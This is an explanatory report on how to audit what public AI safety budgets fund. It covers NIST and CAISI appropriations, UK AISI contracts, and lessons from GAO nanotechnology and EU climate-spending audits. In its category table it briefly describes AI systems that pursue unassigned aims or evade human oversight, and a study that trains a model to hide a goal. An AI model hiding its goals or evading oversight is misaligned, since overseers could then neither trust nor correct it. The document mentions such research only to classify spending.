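# What public budgets labelled AI safety actually fund

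## What would it mean to audit an AI safety budget?

Public AI safety budgets are the money governments set aside to make artificial intelligence less dangerous or more dependable. Most date from 2023 or later. In 2023 Britain set up a taskforce on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States placed its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and now calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada, Japan, Singapore, France and the European Union have similar bodies, and some governments also pay for research on trustworthy or responsible AI.

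Each of these headings is a label under which a government announces or reports money. Auditing a safety budget means asking what each project under the label was for, whereas a conventional auditor checks that an agency spent its money lawfully and recorded it correctly.

The US budget for fiscal year 2026 shows why such an audit would be useful. In January 2026, Congress passed the spending law that covers NIST, together with an explanatory statement, a committee text on how agencies should divide their money. Section 4 of the law gives that statement the same force over the allocation of funds as a joint statement from negotiators of both chambers (Congressional Record, 2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement science at NIST, and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. CAISI could therefore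 get at most about 18 percent of this money.

Later accounts lost this distinction. In *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, an April post on a vendor's blog, Almeida (2026) put the whole sum under a safety heading, although the word "safety" appears in neither of the passages that Federal Budget IQ quotes. Almeida also divided the money into $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for research that included the work of the AI Safety Institute, which is CAISI's old name. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a press statement for an advocacy group that had campaigned for the money, MacKenzie reported the $55 million minimum as a maximum. These errors don't look deliberate, since people who repeat a budget figure tend to drop the qualifying words.

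Legislators have the most direct need for something better. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law but put off possible changes to its funding. Whoever settles that figure will want to know what the present $10 million pays for. Advocates need to know too. In April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group for which MacKenzie wrote, and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding above these levels. The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which worries about catastrophe, to the software company Workday. Presumably they could all sign because the line covers something each of them wants, but they may be hoping for different projects.

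A private foundation that misreads a budget label may leave a gap unfilled because its staff believe Washington already spends $55 million on the problem they care about. A researcher can lose months writing a proposal on deceptive models for a programme that in practice pays for bias audits. The same confusion affects leverage claims, which state that each dollar spent on advocacy moved some larger amount of public money. If only CAISI's share of the $55 million funds safety, an advocate who counts the full amount has overstated the result by a factor of at least five and a half.

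### Eight categories

Nearly everything that governments buy under these labels fits into one of eight categories. The example projects are fictional.

| Category | What it covers | Example project |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People using AI to cause mass harm through biological or chemical weapons or large-scale cyberattack | Biologists measure whether a chatbot helps novices plan the growth of a dangerous virus |
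| Loss of control and alignment | AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, or that evade human oversight | A university group trains a small model to hide a goal, then tries to find the goal in the model's internal activity |
| General model evaluation | Methods for measuring what models can do, with no single harm in view | Statisticians work out how often a tester must repeat a question before a model's score settles |
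| Standards and measurement | Shared terms, test procedures and reference data | A standards agency drafts a common format for reporting AI incidents |
| Fairness and social effects | Discrimination, privacy, jobs, the quality of public information | Sociologists check whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often |
| Ordinary cybersecurity | Protection of computer systems, AI products included, against everyday attack | Engineers build a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from leaking customer records |
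| Adoption support | Help for firms and public bodies that want to use AI | A regional office teaches small manufacturers to choose inspection cameras that run on AI |
| Events and administration | Summits, secretariats, the cost of running grant schemes | A ministry hires a hall and pays delegates' travel for a two-day meeting |

The top two rows cover catastrophic-risk work, whose main purpose is to understand or reduce mass harm from advanced AI, through misuse or through loss of human control. This boundary follows the institutes' own language fairly closely. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank survey from the network's early days, reports that the British, American and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office had all voiced concern about chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and loss of control over systems smarter than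 people. The survey also lists other work, such as drafting standards, organising summits and detecting deepfakes. The EU office also enforces a law, and both it and the Singaporean body have to weigh safety against innovation and the spread of AI. One institute's budget can therefore include spending in all eight rows.

### Where the borders are hard

Research on a technology's risks differs from using the technology to make something else safer, and officials have mixed the two up before. In *Nanotechnology* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, reviewed 119 projects that five federal agencies had reported as research on the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a billionth of a metre. The auditors rejected that description for 22 of them. Many of these used nanotechnology to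 clean polluted soil or water, or to detect hazards such as toxic gas in workplaces. A gas sensor protects workers, but developing one doesn't show whether nanomaterials harm the people who handle them.

Programme managers told the auditors that they had chosen the risk heading because no other heading was closer. The scheme introduced in fiscal year 2005 had dropped an earlier category for environmental improvement, which left projects already under way without a matching one. The main reason to have eight categories for AI, and not just a safety heading and a remainder, is that projects without their own heading end up under the nearest respectable one.

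An AI model that spots cracks in railway bridges makes trains safer, but it belongs under adoption support. A study of how that model fails when its camera fogs up does concern a risk of AI, though the risk is ordinary and the study belongs under general evaluation or standards.

Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people buying the parts of a dangerous virus, is harder to classify because it lowers the risk of a man-made epidemic whether or not AI is involved. OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for governments that tag foreign aid by its environmental aims, covers a similar case. A project to strengthen a health system against diseases spread by water or by carriers such as mosquitoes counts as climate adaptation if climate change drove its design, but not if the project documents never mention climate, even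 if the clinics look identical. By that reasoning, DNA screening is catastrophic-risk work if the funder paid for it because AI might help people design pathogens, and ordinary biosecurity otherwise.

Cyber evaluations are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that the same test can serve two purposes. Measuring how well a model finds and exploits software flaws could help a government judge whether a small group could use the model to shut down a power grid, which is a question about catastrophic misuse. It could equally help a software company decide which bugs to fix first. Even "cybercrime", which the think-tank lists as a severe risk, ranges from card fraud to an attack on every hospital in a region. Two clues to the purpose are the scale of the harm being considered and whether the model is used in the attack or is its target. Protecting a bank's chatbot from hostile instructions,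 for example, is ordinary security. Research on preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could serve either purpose, because the funder might fear that a weapons programme will get a copy or only that a company will lose a trade secret. If the published summary contains only "AI security research", an outsider cannot tell which.

Basic evaluation science is probably the hardest category to audit, because it serves several aims at once. A better way to estimate the error in a test score helps people who test for knowledge of nerve agents as well as people who test customer-service bots. GAO found the same problem in nanotechnology. NIST was measuring the size, shape and chemical composition of nanomaterials, which people need to know to handle them safely, but it reported the money under instruments, measurement and standards. Medical researchers developing ways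 to deliver drugs with nanomaterials also learned how toxic the materials were. Neither effort was counted as risk research, which was correct under the definition in force.

### The primary-purpose test

The subcommittee that coordinated federal nanotechnology programmes limited the risk heading to "efforts whose primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks" from the technology. The primary-purpose test for AI budgets borrows this idea, so a project counts under a label only if the labelled aim is its main aim. To count as catastrophic-risk work, a project must mainly aim to understand or reduce mass harm from advanced AI.

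Research statistics have long used this test. OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the Frascati Manual, the international rulebook for counting research money, recommends sorting public research by the funder's primary objective. In its example, a defence ministry pays for fuel cells to power remote military sites, and the money is counted under defence even though the engineering concerns energy. An aircraft project may serve the air force, export sales and civil aviation together. Governments can record all of those objectives in their own statistics, but international statistics count the project under the primary one.

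The handbook on aid has a more practical test, under which an aim is "principal" if the activity "would not have been funded but for that objective". For AI, a reader of grant summaries can try to judge whether the funder would have paid for the project if nobody worried about mass harm from AI. The funder would almost certainly have paid for a common incident-reporting format, since insurers and regulators would want one anyway, but perhaps not for a study of models that hide their goals. Under the OECD rules, officials judge by the purpose written down when the funder agreed to pay, so useful side effects do not count.

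Written purposes are an imperfect guide. A researcher who needs money for ordinary robustness work can add a paragraph on catastrophe to please the funder. Officials might equally describe work on biological misuse as national security because ministers prefer that phrase. A test based on likely outcomes would be worse, though. Almost any AI research might one day help reduce a catastrophic risk, so nearly everything would pass.

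The aid handbook lets an activity have several principal aims, so budget shares based on it may not add up to 100%. The Frascati approach works better for calculating shares that do. The auditor puts each project in one category and notes any secondary aim. The OECD suggests using such notes for sensitivity analysis, which here means checking how much the total changes if the category boundaries change.

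### Why the relevant share is a range

The relevant share is the fraction of a labelled budget that goes to projects passing the primary-purpose test for catastrophic-risk work. It has to be a range because some published records don't make a project's main aim clear. The lower end includes only projects that clearly pass, and the upper end adds those that might.

An imaginary £100 million programme spends £28 million on projects that plainly concern misuse or loss of control, £22 million on evaluation work with vague summaries, £40 million on fairness, standards and training courses for firms, and £10 million on administration. The relevant share is 28 to 50 percent, depending on how much of the evaluation work concerns those risks.

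A single figure would look tidier, and people who track climate aid have tried to produce one. One difficulty is that a tag applies to a whole activity even when some parts have more to do with climate than others, as the OECD explains in its notes on the data. The usual remedy is to count a fixed share of each project that has climate as a secondary aim. ONE Campaign's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* counts 40 percent of such projects' value, but calls that share "quite arbitrary", too high for some donors and perhaps too low for others. Counting 40 percent of the uncertain £22 million would give the imaginary programme a relevant share of 37 percent. That figure could be mistaken for a measurement, though nearly a quarter of it would come from the 40 percent assumption.

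Administration causes a smaller ambiguity. The Frascati chapter in principle excludes the cost of running grant schemes from research totals, but notes that this cost is hard to separate in a budget. If the auditor spreads the £10 million of administration across the projects in proportion to their size, the range rises to between 31 and 56 percent. Leaving administration in its own row and dividing by the whole budget is simpler and keeps the cost visible.

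The width of the range depends mostly on how much a government publishes, so it is not a statistical margin of error. A full list of projects with clear summaries will give a narrow range, while a total alone may give one too wide to use. The NIST figures are close to a bare total. Nobody can derive a relevant share from $55 million and $10 million alone, because CAISI also does standards work and the other $45 million or more might include some tests for dangerous abilities.

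A budget with a low relevant share may still be well spent. The hiring-tool study in the table could spare thousands of people an unfair rejection. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argue that technical standards, test methods and objective evaluation have to exist before any federal system for governing AI can work, and that argument does not depend on catastrophe. Congress asked CAISI for research, standards and testing. If the centre spends its $10 million on those things, it has followed its instructions, and anyone who reports the money as something else is mistaken. Passing the test also doesn't show that a project is good, since a badly designed study of bioweapon risk passes as easily as a well-designed one. The audit establishes only what the money funded, and people on both sides of the argument over whether it was well spent need those figures.

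## How can public money be followed from an announcement to a project?

Public money reaches a project in stages. A government announces a sum, a legislature authorises the spending, a department divides its total among programmes, and officials sign grants and contracts. Later the department reports what it spent, and the people it paid produce test results, papers or software. Only the grants and contracts describe individual projects, so an auditor cannot estimate the share relevant to AI safety without them. The auditor also needs the other records to check whether the projects add up to the announced sum.

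| Stage | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press releases, speeches | Press releases, executive orders | Commission press releases |
| Appropriation | Supply Estimates and their explanatory memoranda | Appropriations acts and their explanatory statements | Annual EU budget |
| Allocation | Internal budget letters, replies to questions | Agency budget requests, for what the agency planned | Work programmes on the Funding and Tenders Portal |
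| Award or contract | Gateway to Research, Find a Tender, Contracts Finder | National Science Foundation (NSF) award search, USAspending | CORDIS, the Funding and Tenders Portal |
| Outturn | Annual report and accounts, monthly payment files | USAspending, later budget requests | Annual accounts |
| Project output | Publications, Gateway to Research | Publications, NSF award search | Publications, CORDIS |

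### Announcement and appropriation

An announcement gives a label and a total, and sometimes a number of years. It rarely shows whether the legislature has approved the money or whether it comes from an existing budget. Some headline figures are only proposals. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of US federal grants, report that a national commission proposed in 2021 that federal spending on non-military AI research double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. A group of senators later endorsed the target. Neither had the power to appropriate the money.

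An appropriation is money that a legislature has authorised a public body to spend. Britain's Parliament votes it through documents called Supply Estimates, which show the legal limit on a department's spending under broad headings. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI as a directorate, has a Main Estimate and later a Supplementary Estimate that revises it, each with an explanatory memorandum, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. AISI has no Estimate of its own, so readers rely on the memorandum for any mention of it.

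In the United States, the appropriations act usually gives an agency one sum for a large account. The explanatory statement breaks that sum down, and it is the source of the figures of $55 million for NIST and $10 million for CAISI. Agencies also publish budget requests before Congress acts. These describe each programme at more length than the act does, which helps outsiders work out what officials mean by a programme's name. The amounts in a request are what the administration wanted, and Congress often approves different ones.

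The EU's annual budget is broader still, with one line for a whole programme. The work programme, which the European Commission adopts next, is more useful because it splits the money into topics, each with an indicative budget and a description of what applicants should deliver. The Funding and Tenders Portal lists these topics.

### Allocation

An allocation is the amount a department plans to give a programme from its authorised total. In Britain, this is the hardest stage for outsiders to see. DSIT (2026) describes the process in a statement on who answers to Parliament for its money. The Treasury agrees overall limits, the permanent secretary passes budgets down to directors general, and letters set out what each arm's-length body (a public body that runs its own affairs, such as a research funder) may spend. A programme's budget can change at any of these steps without a new vote.

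Someone without the letters can ask for the information, but the wording of the request matters a good deal. The freedom of information request to DSIT asked, among other things, for the department's annual budget. DSIT took 20 days to reply and withheld the figure under two exemptions, because the initial budget was already public and the final one would be published later. The reply did name the documents that hold each figure. Freedom of information law works better for facts that nobody plans to publish, such as how a directorate divided its money between teams or what a contractor had to deliver.

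### Awards and contracts

An award is the first record that names a recipient. In Britain, the Find a Grant service advertises schemes that are open or about to open, with their aims and rules, but doesn't list the winners. Gateway to Research lists projects that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has paid for, usually with an abstract, a lead organisation and a value. An auditor can use the abstracts to classify the projects.

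Gateway to Research, UKRI's database, matters because DSIT passes most of its grant money to arm's-length bodies before anyone picks a project. DSIT budgeted about £12.8 billion for grants in 2025–26, of which these bodies were to hand out £9.0 billion. Grants that DSIT pays directly need not appear in the database. DSIT enters its own schemes in a separate grants register, which the Cabinet Office publishes once a year.

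Contracts above a threshold go into Find a Tender, and many smaller ones go into Contracts Finder. Officials type in the entries, so a notice's title may not describe the contract. A September 2025 notice from DSIT (2025), titled "5000000", sought a supplier of participants for about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something harmful, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. A 2024 notice from DSIT (2024) for biology evaluations is titled "235084". Searching titles for "AI safety" would miss both notices, though both clearly matter to an audit of catastrophic-risk work.

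The EU's research database, CORDIS, gives each project's objective, partners and EU contribution, and often its reports. It covers the research programmes, so it leaves out service contracts and the salaries of the Commission's AI Office. The portal also has projects from programmes that pay for deployment and skills. In the United States, the NSF award search gives the abstract, investigator, dates and amount for each research grant. NSF may release a large grant in yearly instalments, so the amount awarded to date can be well below the intended total.

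### What American spending records leave out

USAspending, the US federal government's site for grants, contracts and loans, is a poor source for adding up AI spending, according to Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises his remarks at a Stanford workshop in October 2019. Page said that data on the site is often missing or mislabelled, and that transactions often carry little description. Some programmes might also be "rebranded with AI keywords", which would inflate estimates of how fast AI spending was growing. He advised checking several sources against each other.

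The rebranding that worried Page is a form of relabelling, which means reporting money under a new heading without a matching change in what it buys. The workshop summary has no estimate of how often this happens and doesn't show that any particular agency did it, but it gives a reason to check. An auditor can do this by finding the same programme in a budget request from before the new label existed and comparing the two descriptions.

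Bateyko and Levy, both at Cornell University, measured the opposite problem, AI money not mentioned in the short records. Their source was notices of funding opportunity, the long documents in which an agency explains what a grant is for and how it will choose recipients. They collected 40,514 complete notices published between 2009 and 2024 from Grants.gov, the federal portal, leaving out defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the notices for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 matches. They then read the matches by hand and removed 226, some because the term appeared only in a boilerplate appendix.

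Of the 407 notices that remained, 298 funded AI directly. Among these, 124 paid for research, 108 for education and training, and 60 for building or using AI tools, while six encouraged partnerships with business. The other 109 only suggested AI as a way to reach some other goal. For example, the Centers for Disease Control proposed using machine learning to identify spina bifida. Very little of this resembles work on catastrophic risk, although a 2024 State Department grant to reduce the risks of AI-enabled chemical design probably does.

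The two researchers then checked whether they could have found the same grants from shorter records. Only 68 of the 407 summaries on Grants.gov, or 17 percent, contained any of their AI terms. They also searched 31,508 USAspending transactions for fiscal year 2024 under the programme codes attached to the notices. Of 55 programmes, 36 had a record with an AI term, so a search of the spending data alone would have missed about a third of them.

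That last figure is less certain than it looks. Bateyko and Levy point out that a recipient may not have used AI, in which case a record that doesn't mention it is correct, and that clerical errors make the match between notices and programme codes less reliable. Their collection also lacks NSF and the National Institutes of Health, probably because both run their own portals, so it underrepresents basic research.

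The records also don't show what recipients do with the money. Housing officials bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants, and some used them with facial recognition to watch tenants, but the records don't mention the cameras or the software. Only nine of the 407 notices included explicit conditions on AI, so a notice is decent evidence of what the agency wanted but weaker evidence of what it got.

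The rebranding Page warns about makes a keyword total too high, and the thin records that the Cornell results show make it too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

### Outturn and output

Outturn is the amount actually spent by the end of the financial year. For a British department, it appears in the annual report and accounts, which are reliable on totals but group very different things together. One line in DSIT's report for 2024–25 covered £2,047.5 million of capital spending on science and research. In January 2026, a written parliamentary question cited the table and line and asked for a breakdown. The minister's reply four days later, *Research and Science* (Murray, 2026), split the sum into nine parts. Just over half, £1,043 million, went on association with the EU's Horizon research programme and its Copernicus satellite programme, and £607 million went to the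 UK Space Agency. Any MP can ask a similar question about AISI, and a question that cites a published line is harder to answer vaguely.

DSIT also publishes monthly files of payments above £25,000. The May 2025 file includes a £290 million payment to the research council for engineering and physical sciences, and tracing that money further requires UKRI's project database. The same file lists a £92,730.71 payment to the consultancy Deloitte from the "Ai Safety Institute", which ministers had renamed three months earlier. The payment's description is an accounting code, "Digital Tech Nrf-r & D Outsourced Other", and the file has no column for contract numbers, so the entry doesn't show which project the money funded. The same is true of the AI policy team's £1.6 million payment to the innovation charity Nesta.

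Actual spending is harder to piece together for the United States. USAspending shows what agencies have committed and paid, and an agency's later budget requests usually give actual figures for the year before last. Neither source includes a project's findings, so an auditor has to look for papers, code or reports that acknowledge the funding, though many contractors have no reason to publish any.

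### Recurring traps

Governments often announce several years of funding as one sum. A programme worth £60 million over four years averages £15 million a year, so comparing the full £60 million with another country's annual budget overstates the programme's relative size by a factor of four. Dividing by the number of years corrects the error when the announcement gives the period, but contract notices sometimes leave it out.

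The same money can also appear twice. DSIT (2025) listed AISI's Challenge Fund, a grant scheme, on Contracts Finder in March 2025 and again in July, with the same tender number and closing date. Both entries give a value of £50,000 to £200,000, which looks like the size of one grant rather than the whole fund, so adding them together would not give the fund's total.

A larger case appears in DSIT's lists of spending that needed special approval. DSIT (2025) recorded a £97 million contract for temporary and contract staff, approved on 3 June 2025. DSIT also recorded an item with the same name and value, approved on 10 September. This is most likely one contract that was approved twice, but adding up the quarterly lists would count it as £194 million.

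A floor is the least an agency must spend and a ceiling is the most it may spend, so neither shows what it will spend. NIST may spend more than its $55 million floor, and it may give CAISI nothing under the $10 million ceiling. Only outturn, the record of actual spending, shows how much CAISI received. The sum of a floor and a ceiling isn't an amount set in any law, and comparing the two as if both were budgets is misleading.

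Computing time is hard to trace because a government can provide it without paying the recipient. A ministry that owns a supercomputer may let a safety team use it for free, then include a notional value for those hours in the announced total. The grant database shows only the cash, while the cost of the machine is recorded in an infrastructure budget. DSIT's May 2025 payments include three for the Met Office's supercomputer, totalling about £11.7 million, but the payment records do not show who used it. An auditor should list such support separately and ask how the government priced it.

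Staff costs are probably the largest gap in the grant and payment records for a body like AISI. Its employees work for a government department, so their pay goes through the payroll and appears in no grant database. The payment files mostly list outside organisations. DSIT's file for March 2025 shows salaries only where it repaid another department for seconded staff, in two payments totalling about £54,600. Counting only grants will greatly understate the budget of an institute that does most of its research in-house, and a relevant share calculated from grants alone will describe the smaller part of that budget.

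### Tracing one £5 million contract

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is a contract award notice on Find a Tender, dated 3 July 2025. It names Rethink Priorities UK, the British body of a non-profit research group, as the supplier and gives its address in Eastbourne. DSIT concluded the contract on 1 July after receiving 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70 percent of the score, price for 20 and social value for 10.

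The form nonetheless lists the contract among awards made "without prior publication of a call for competition", citing RM6200, a government purchasing system for AI services, as the reason. Suppliers join such a system in advance, and a department can then invite bids from members without advertising to everyone. A search of the database for uncompetitive awards would therefore wrongly include this one.

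The notice lists a total value of £5 million, excluding VAT, but an initial estimate of £2.5 million. It doesn't explain the doubling and lists no options. It also gives no end date, so readers can't work out an annual rate from the total. The title mentions cyber and autonomous capabilities, and the description repeats AISI's general mission, then refers to research and evaluations to support decision-makers. This suggests tests of dangerous abilities, but the notice doesn't specify how many tests, what kind or on whose models.

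An order form, the document the two sides sign, may contain details missing from the public notice. Rethink Priorities had an earlier contract to build "capture the flag" tests, which measure whether a model can carry out the steps of a cyberattack. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) is the order form for that work, with personal details blacked out. It names a key subcontractor, Crystal Peak, which doesn't appear in the public notice. It also allows either side to end the contract on 31 March 2025, because DSIT had not yet confirmed its budget for the next financial year. A contract's value is therefore a poor guide to what the department will spend. The deliverables and prices are in separate schedules.

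DSIT (2025) published the public notice for the same work on 2 October 2025, ten months after the award and two days after the contract's end date. The notice classifies the work as a "surveillance system" and misspells the supplier's name as "Rethinks Priorities", so an exact search for the correct name could miss it. It gives the value as £545,000, while the order form calculates liability from estimated first-year charges of £817,500, exactly one and a half times as much.

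An even earlier contract with the same group may explain the gap. Contracts Finder (2024) lists its value as £155,011.76, rising after an extension to £232,517.64, which is also one and a half times as much. The capture-the-flag order allowed four months plus two more, so its higher figure may include the extra months. That figure may equally come from a legal formula for capping damages. Neither document shows which explanation is right, and the two readings differ by £272,500.

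The notice for the £5 million contract does not show whether DSIT has paid any of the money. Searching DSIT's payment files for the supplier's name could show how much it paid and when. DSIT lists files for every month of 2025, but those for July to September, the contract's first three months, are dated 31 July 2026 on the government's open data site.

A match would not necessarily show what the payment was for. DSIT's file for September 2025 has columns for a contract number and a project code, but both are blank in the first four rows. Those rows are all grants to research bodies, for which a contract number would be unusual. If the columns are also blank for suppliers, a payment under this contract will look the same as a payment under any other deal with Rethink Priorities UK.

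AISI has published cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an analysis showing that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete unaided had been doubling every few months. The contract might have supported either piece of work or neither, since the notice names no deliverable to match to a publication. The public record gives only a supplier, a title and a value. The quickest way to learn more would be a freedom of information request for the order specification, the schedule that sets out what the supplier has to deliver.

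## How do auditors decide whether a project deserves its label?

An auditor with a complete list of projects has to decide what each one was mainly for. Two careful readers can disagree, and the agency that funded the project may disagree with both. GAO faced this problem twice in its audits of nanotechnology research, the closest precedent for an audit of AI safety spending. The disputed label was research on nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment.

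### GAO's nanotechnology audits

In fiscal year 2006, 13 US agencies put about $1.3 billion into nanotechnology research. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates their work, reported that $37.7 million of this, or 3 percent, paid for research on risks. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, had questioned the accuracy of such reporting, and five senators asked GAO how much risk research the agencies were really doing.

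GAO examined all 119 projects that five agencies had put under the risk heading. These agencies accounted for 96 percent of the reported money. Members of its team assessed the projects independently, using abstracts, grant applications and other agency documents. If a classification looked questionable, they raised it with the agency and changed their verdict when the agency's evidence supported the label.

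The 22 projects that failed cost $6.5 million out of $37 million, or about 18 percent, which GAO rounds to 20 in its summary. The table compares these results with a second audit, which covered fiscal year 2010 and added the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

| Agency | Reported as risk research, 2006 | Rejected by GAO | Reported as risk research, 2010 | Unclear to GAO |
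|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 66 projects, $21.1m | 20, $6.4m | 49 projects, $27.1m | 20, $10.0m |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 18, $5.6m | 0 | 58, $27.7m | 3, $1.3m |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | 23, $4.3m | 2, $0.1m | 49, $9.8m | 2, $0.1m |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10, $3.6m | 0 | 32, $17.6m | 3, $0.8m |
| NIST | 2, $2.4m | 0 | 11, $3.4m | 6, $1.8m |
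| FDA | not covered | not covered | 29, $5.3m | 9, $1.5m |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | not covered | not covered | 8, $0.5m | 0 |
| Total | 119, $37.0m | 22, $6.5m | 236, $91.4m | 43, $15.5m |

NSF paid for 20 of the 22 rejected projects. About 30 percent of the money it had reported as risk research failed the test, compared with less than 1 percent at the other four agencies combined. NSF funds basic science in almost every field. The Environmental Protection Agency and NIOSH are responsible for protecting the environment and workers, so most of what they fund on a new technology probably does concern its risks. Auditors of AI safety budgets should expect the loosest labelling at general science funders, and shouldn't apply one agency's error rate to another.

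GAO blamed both the missing heading for environmental uses of nanotechnology and a lack of guidance on whether to split a project's cost between headings. NSF split the costs of its 16 nanotechnology research centres, many of which do some work on risks, but the other four agencies did not split any projects. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects the figures for the White House, looked only at each agency's totals, so a misplaced project, such as a water filter under the risk heading, would not have stood out.

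GAO recommended that the White House science office give agencies better guidance. The office's director, John Marburger, mostly accepted the findings but disputed the remedy. He wrote that the budget total was "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that agencies already had extensive instructions. He thought small reporting differences did not harm coordination between agencies. His point about interpretation is fair for a study of how a nanoscale drug behaves in the body, but much weaker for a water filter. He may also have been right that programme managers who meet regularly can coordinate without exact totals, but legislators and outside funders don't attend those meetings and have to rely on the published figure.

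The second audit, which GAO published in 2012, found that reported risk research had grown from about $38 million to $90 million a year, or about 5 percent of all federal nanotechnology research. This time two analysts read every project independently, discussed their disagreements, and then asked the agencies about doubtful cases. GAO also stopped short of declaring any project to be in the wrong place, because deciding what a project is primarily for is "inherently subjective". It instead listed 43 of the 236 projects, or 18 percent, as not clearly about risks. The first audit's figure of 18 percent matches only by coincidence, since it was a share of money and covered projects that GAO rejected outright.

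Including the doubtful projects raised the totals but hardly changed the growth rate. At the five agencies in both audits, reported risk research grew from $37.0 million to $85.6 million, or 2.3 times. The part that GAO accepted grew from $30.5 million to $71.7 million, or 2.4 times. The comparison is rough, because the verdicts differ between the audits and NIH's 2010 figure includes money from the 2009 economic stimulus.

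Agencies were still using different rules in 2010. NSF officials told GAO that they reported any project with some relevance to risk, whatever its main purpose. NIOSH reported all its nanotechnology research as risk research, on the grounds that this was its mission, and the FDA did the same with its research on regulating nanotechnology. NIH put each project under one heading, while NIST and NSF sometimes reported part of a project. The only written guidance was a one-sentence definition in an OMB circular, which didn't make clear, for example, whether a study of how well a nanoscale drug works counts as research on health risks.

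GAO repeated its 2008 recommendation in its 2012 report, but later closed it as "Not Implemented" because the science office had issued no new guidance. It closed two other 2012 recommendations, on performance measures and cost estimates, the same way. Congress's auditors had access to every project file and still failed to change how the agencies assigned projects to one heading. Outside auditors of AI budgets will probably have to reclassify the projects on their own each time a government publishes a new total.

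### Percentage markers in the EU climate budget

The European Union uses a simpler method for climate spending. It promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission, its executive, reported €216 billion, or 20.1 percent. Officials counted 100, 40 or 0 percent of the money in each part of the budget, depending on whether they expected it to make a significant, moderate or negligible contribution to climate goals. They adapted these markers from the OECD's scheme for tagging foreign aid, which the OECD did not design to produce exact amounts.

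The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) re-examined the markers for every programme that supplied more than 2 percent of the reported total. The auditors kept the Commission's three percentages but checked whether each programme had the right one, using scientific studies, their earlier audits and tests of individual projects. They concluded that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion and that the correct figure was about €144 billion, or 13 percent of the budget, though they call these amounts indicative.

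Over 80 percent of the correction came from farming. The Commission had counted all of the €16.1 billion paid to farmers in areas with natural constraints, such as mountains. The auditors removed the full amount because the payments don't directly address climate change and because they encourage farmers to keep up production that causes emissions. The auditors also removed €9.2 billion for railways. One EU fund had counted €15.3 billion of rail projects at 100 percent, while other funds counted similar projects at 40 percent, so the auditors applied 40 percent to both.

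Some markers rested on several assumptions. Farmers who receive direct payments risk a penalty if they break environmental rules, and the Commission used a penalty rate of 20 percent to estimate the climate value of those rules. It then classed that 20 percent of the payments as making a moderate contribution, which meant counting 40 percent of it as climate spending. The result was 8 percent of the payments, or €17.5 billion. The auditors reduced this figure to zero after finding that actual penalties were far below 20 percent and that many farmers only received a warning.

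A marker can also change after the money has gone out. The Commission applied the markers from its next budget period to older transport and energy projects. Reported climate spending in that programme rose from €11 billion to €21 billion, although the projects were the same. Anyone who compared the two published totals would have taken this relabelling for a near-doubling of effort.

Suppose an AI programme makes 50 grants of £1 million each, and ten are mainly about catastrophic risk. A fixed 40 percent marker would count £20 million, while someone reading each project would count £10 million. If the funder replaced those ten grants with training courses the next year, the marker would still count £20 million. A marker set too high overcounts across the whole programme, so the errors don't cancel as the programme grows. Someone reading each project also makes mistakes, but some will probably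 be too high and others too low.

Markers are nonetheless easy to apply to a budget of a trillion euros, and nobody could read every farm payment. The two methods work well together if auditors read a sample to check the marker. The Commission applied a 40 percent marker to EU money for community-led local development in rural areas and counted €6.8 billion of it as climate spending. Auditors had examined 78 of these projects for another report, and only one had a link to climate action. In a smaller check on research grants, the court found that nine of 24 markers were unreasonable.

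The problem continued after the 2022 audit. The Commission estimated that about €275 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund would support climate goals. The European Court of Auditors warned in *Green transition* (2024) that this could be at least €34.5 billion too high, according to Eunews (2024).

### Coding AI projects step by step

When an AI safety programme has tens or hundreds of projects, it is practical to read the text for each one and assign it to a category under fixed rules, which researchers call coding. The procedure below broadly follows GAO's, with some additions that make the result easier for outsiders to check.

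Auditors need a rulebook that defines each of the eight categories, gives examples from both sides of every difficult boundary, and lists the documents that coders may use. The abstract from the time of the award is usually the best choice, since later reports describe what the researchers ended up doing. The rulebook also has to define a project. GAO let each agency use its own definition and then had to merge entries, including 14 NIH supplementary grants that belonged with their main grants. The rules should also cover whether to split the budget of a large centre and what to do with an empty abstract. The coders should try the rules on 20 or 30 projects, revise whatever confuses them, and then make no further changes.

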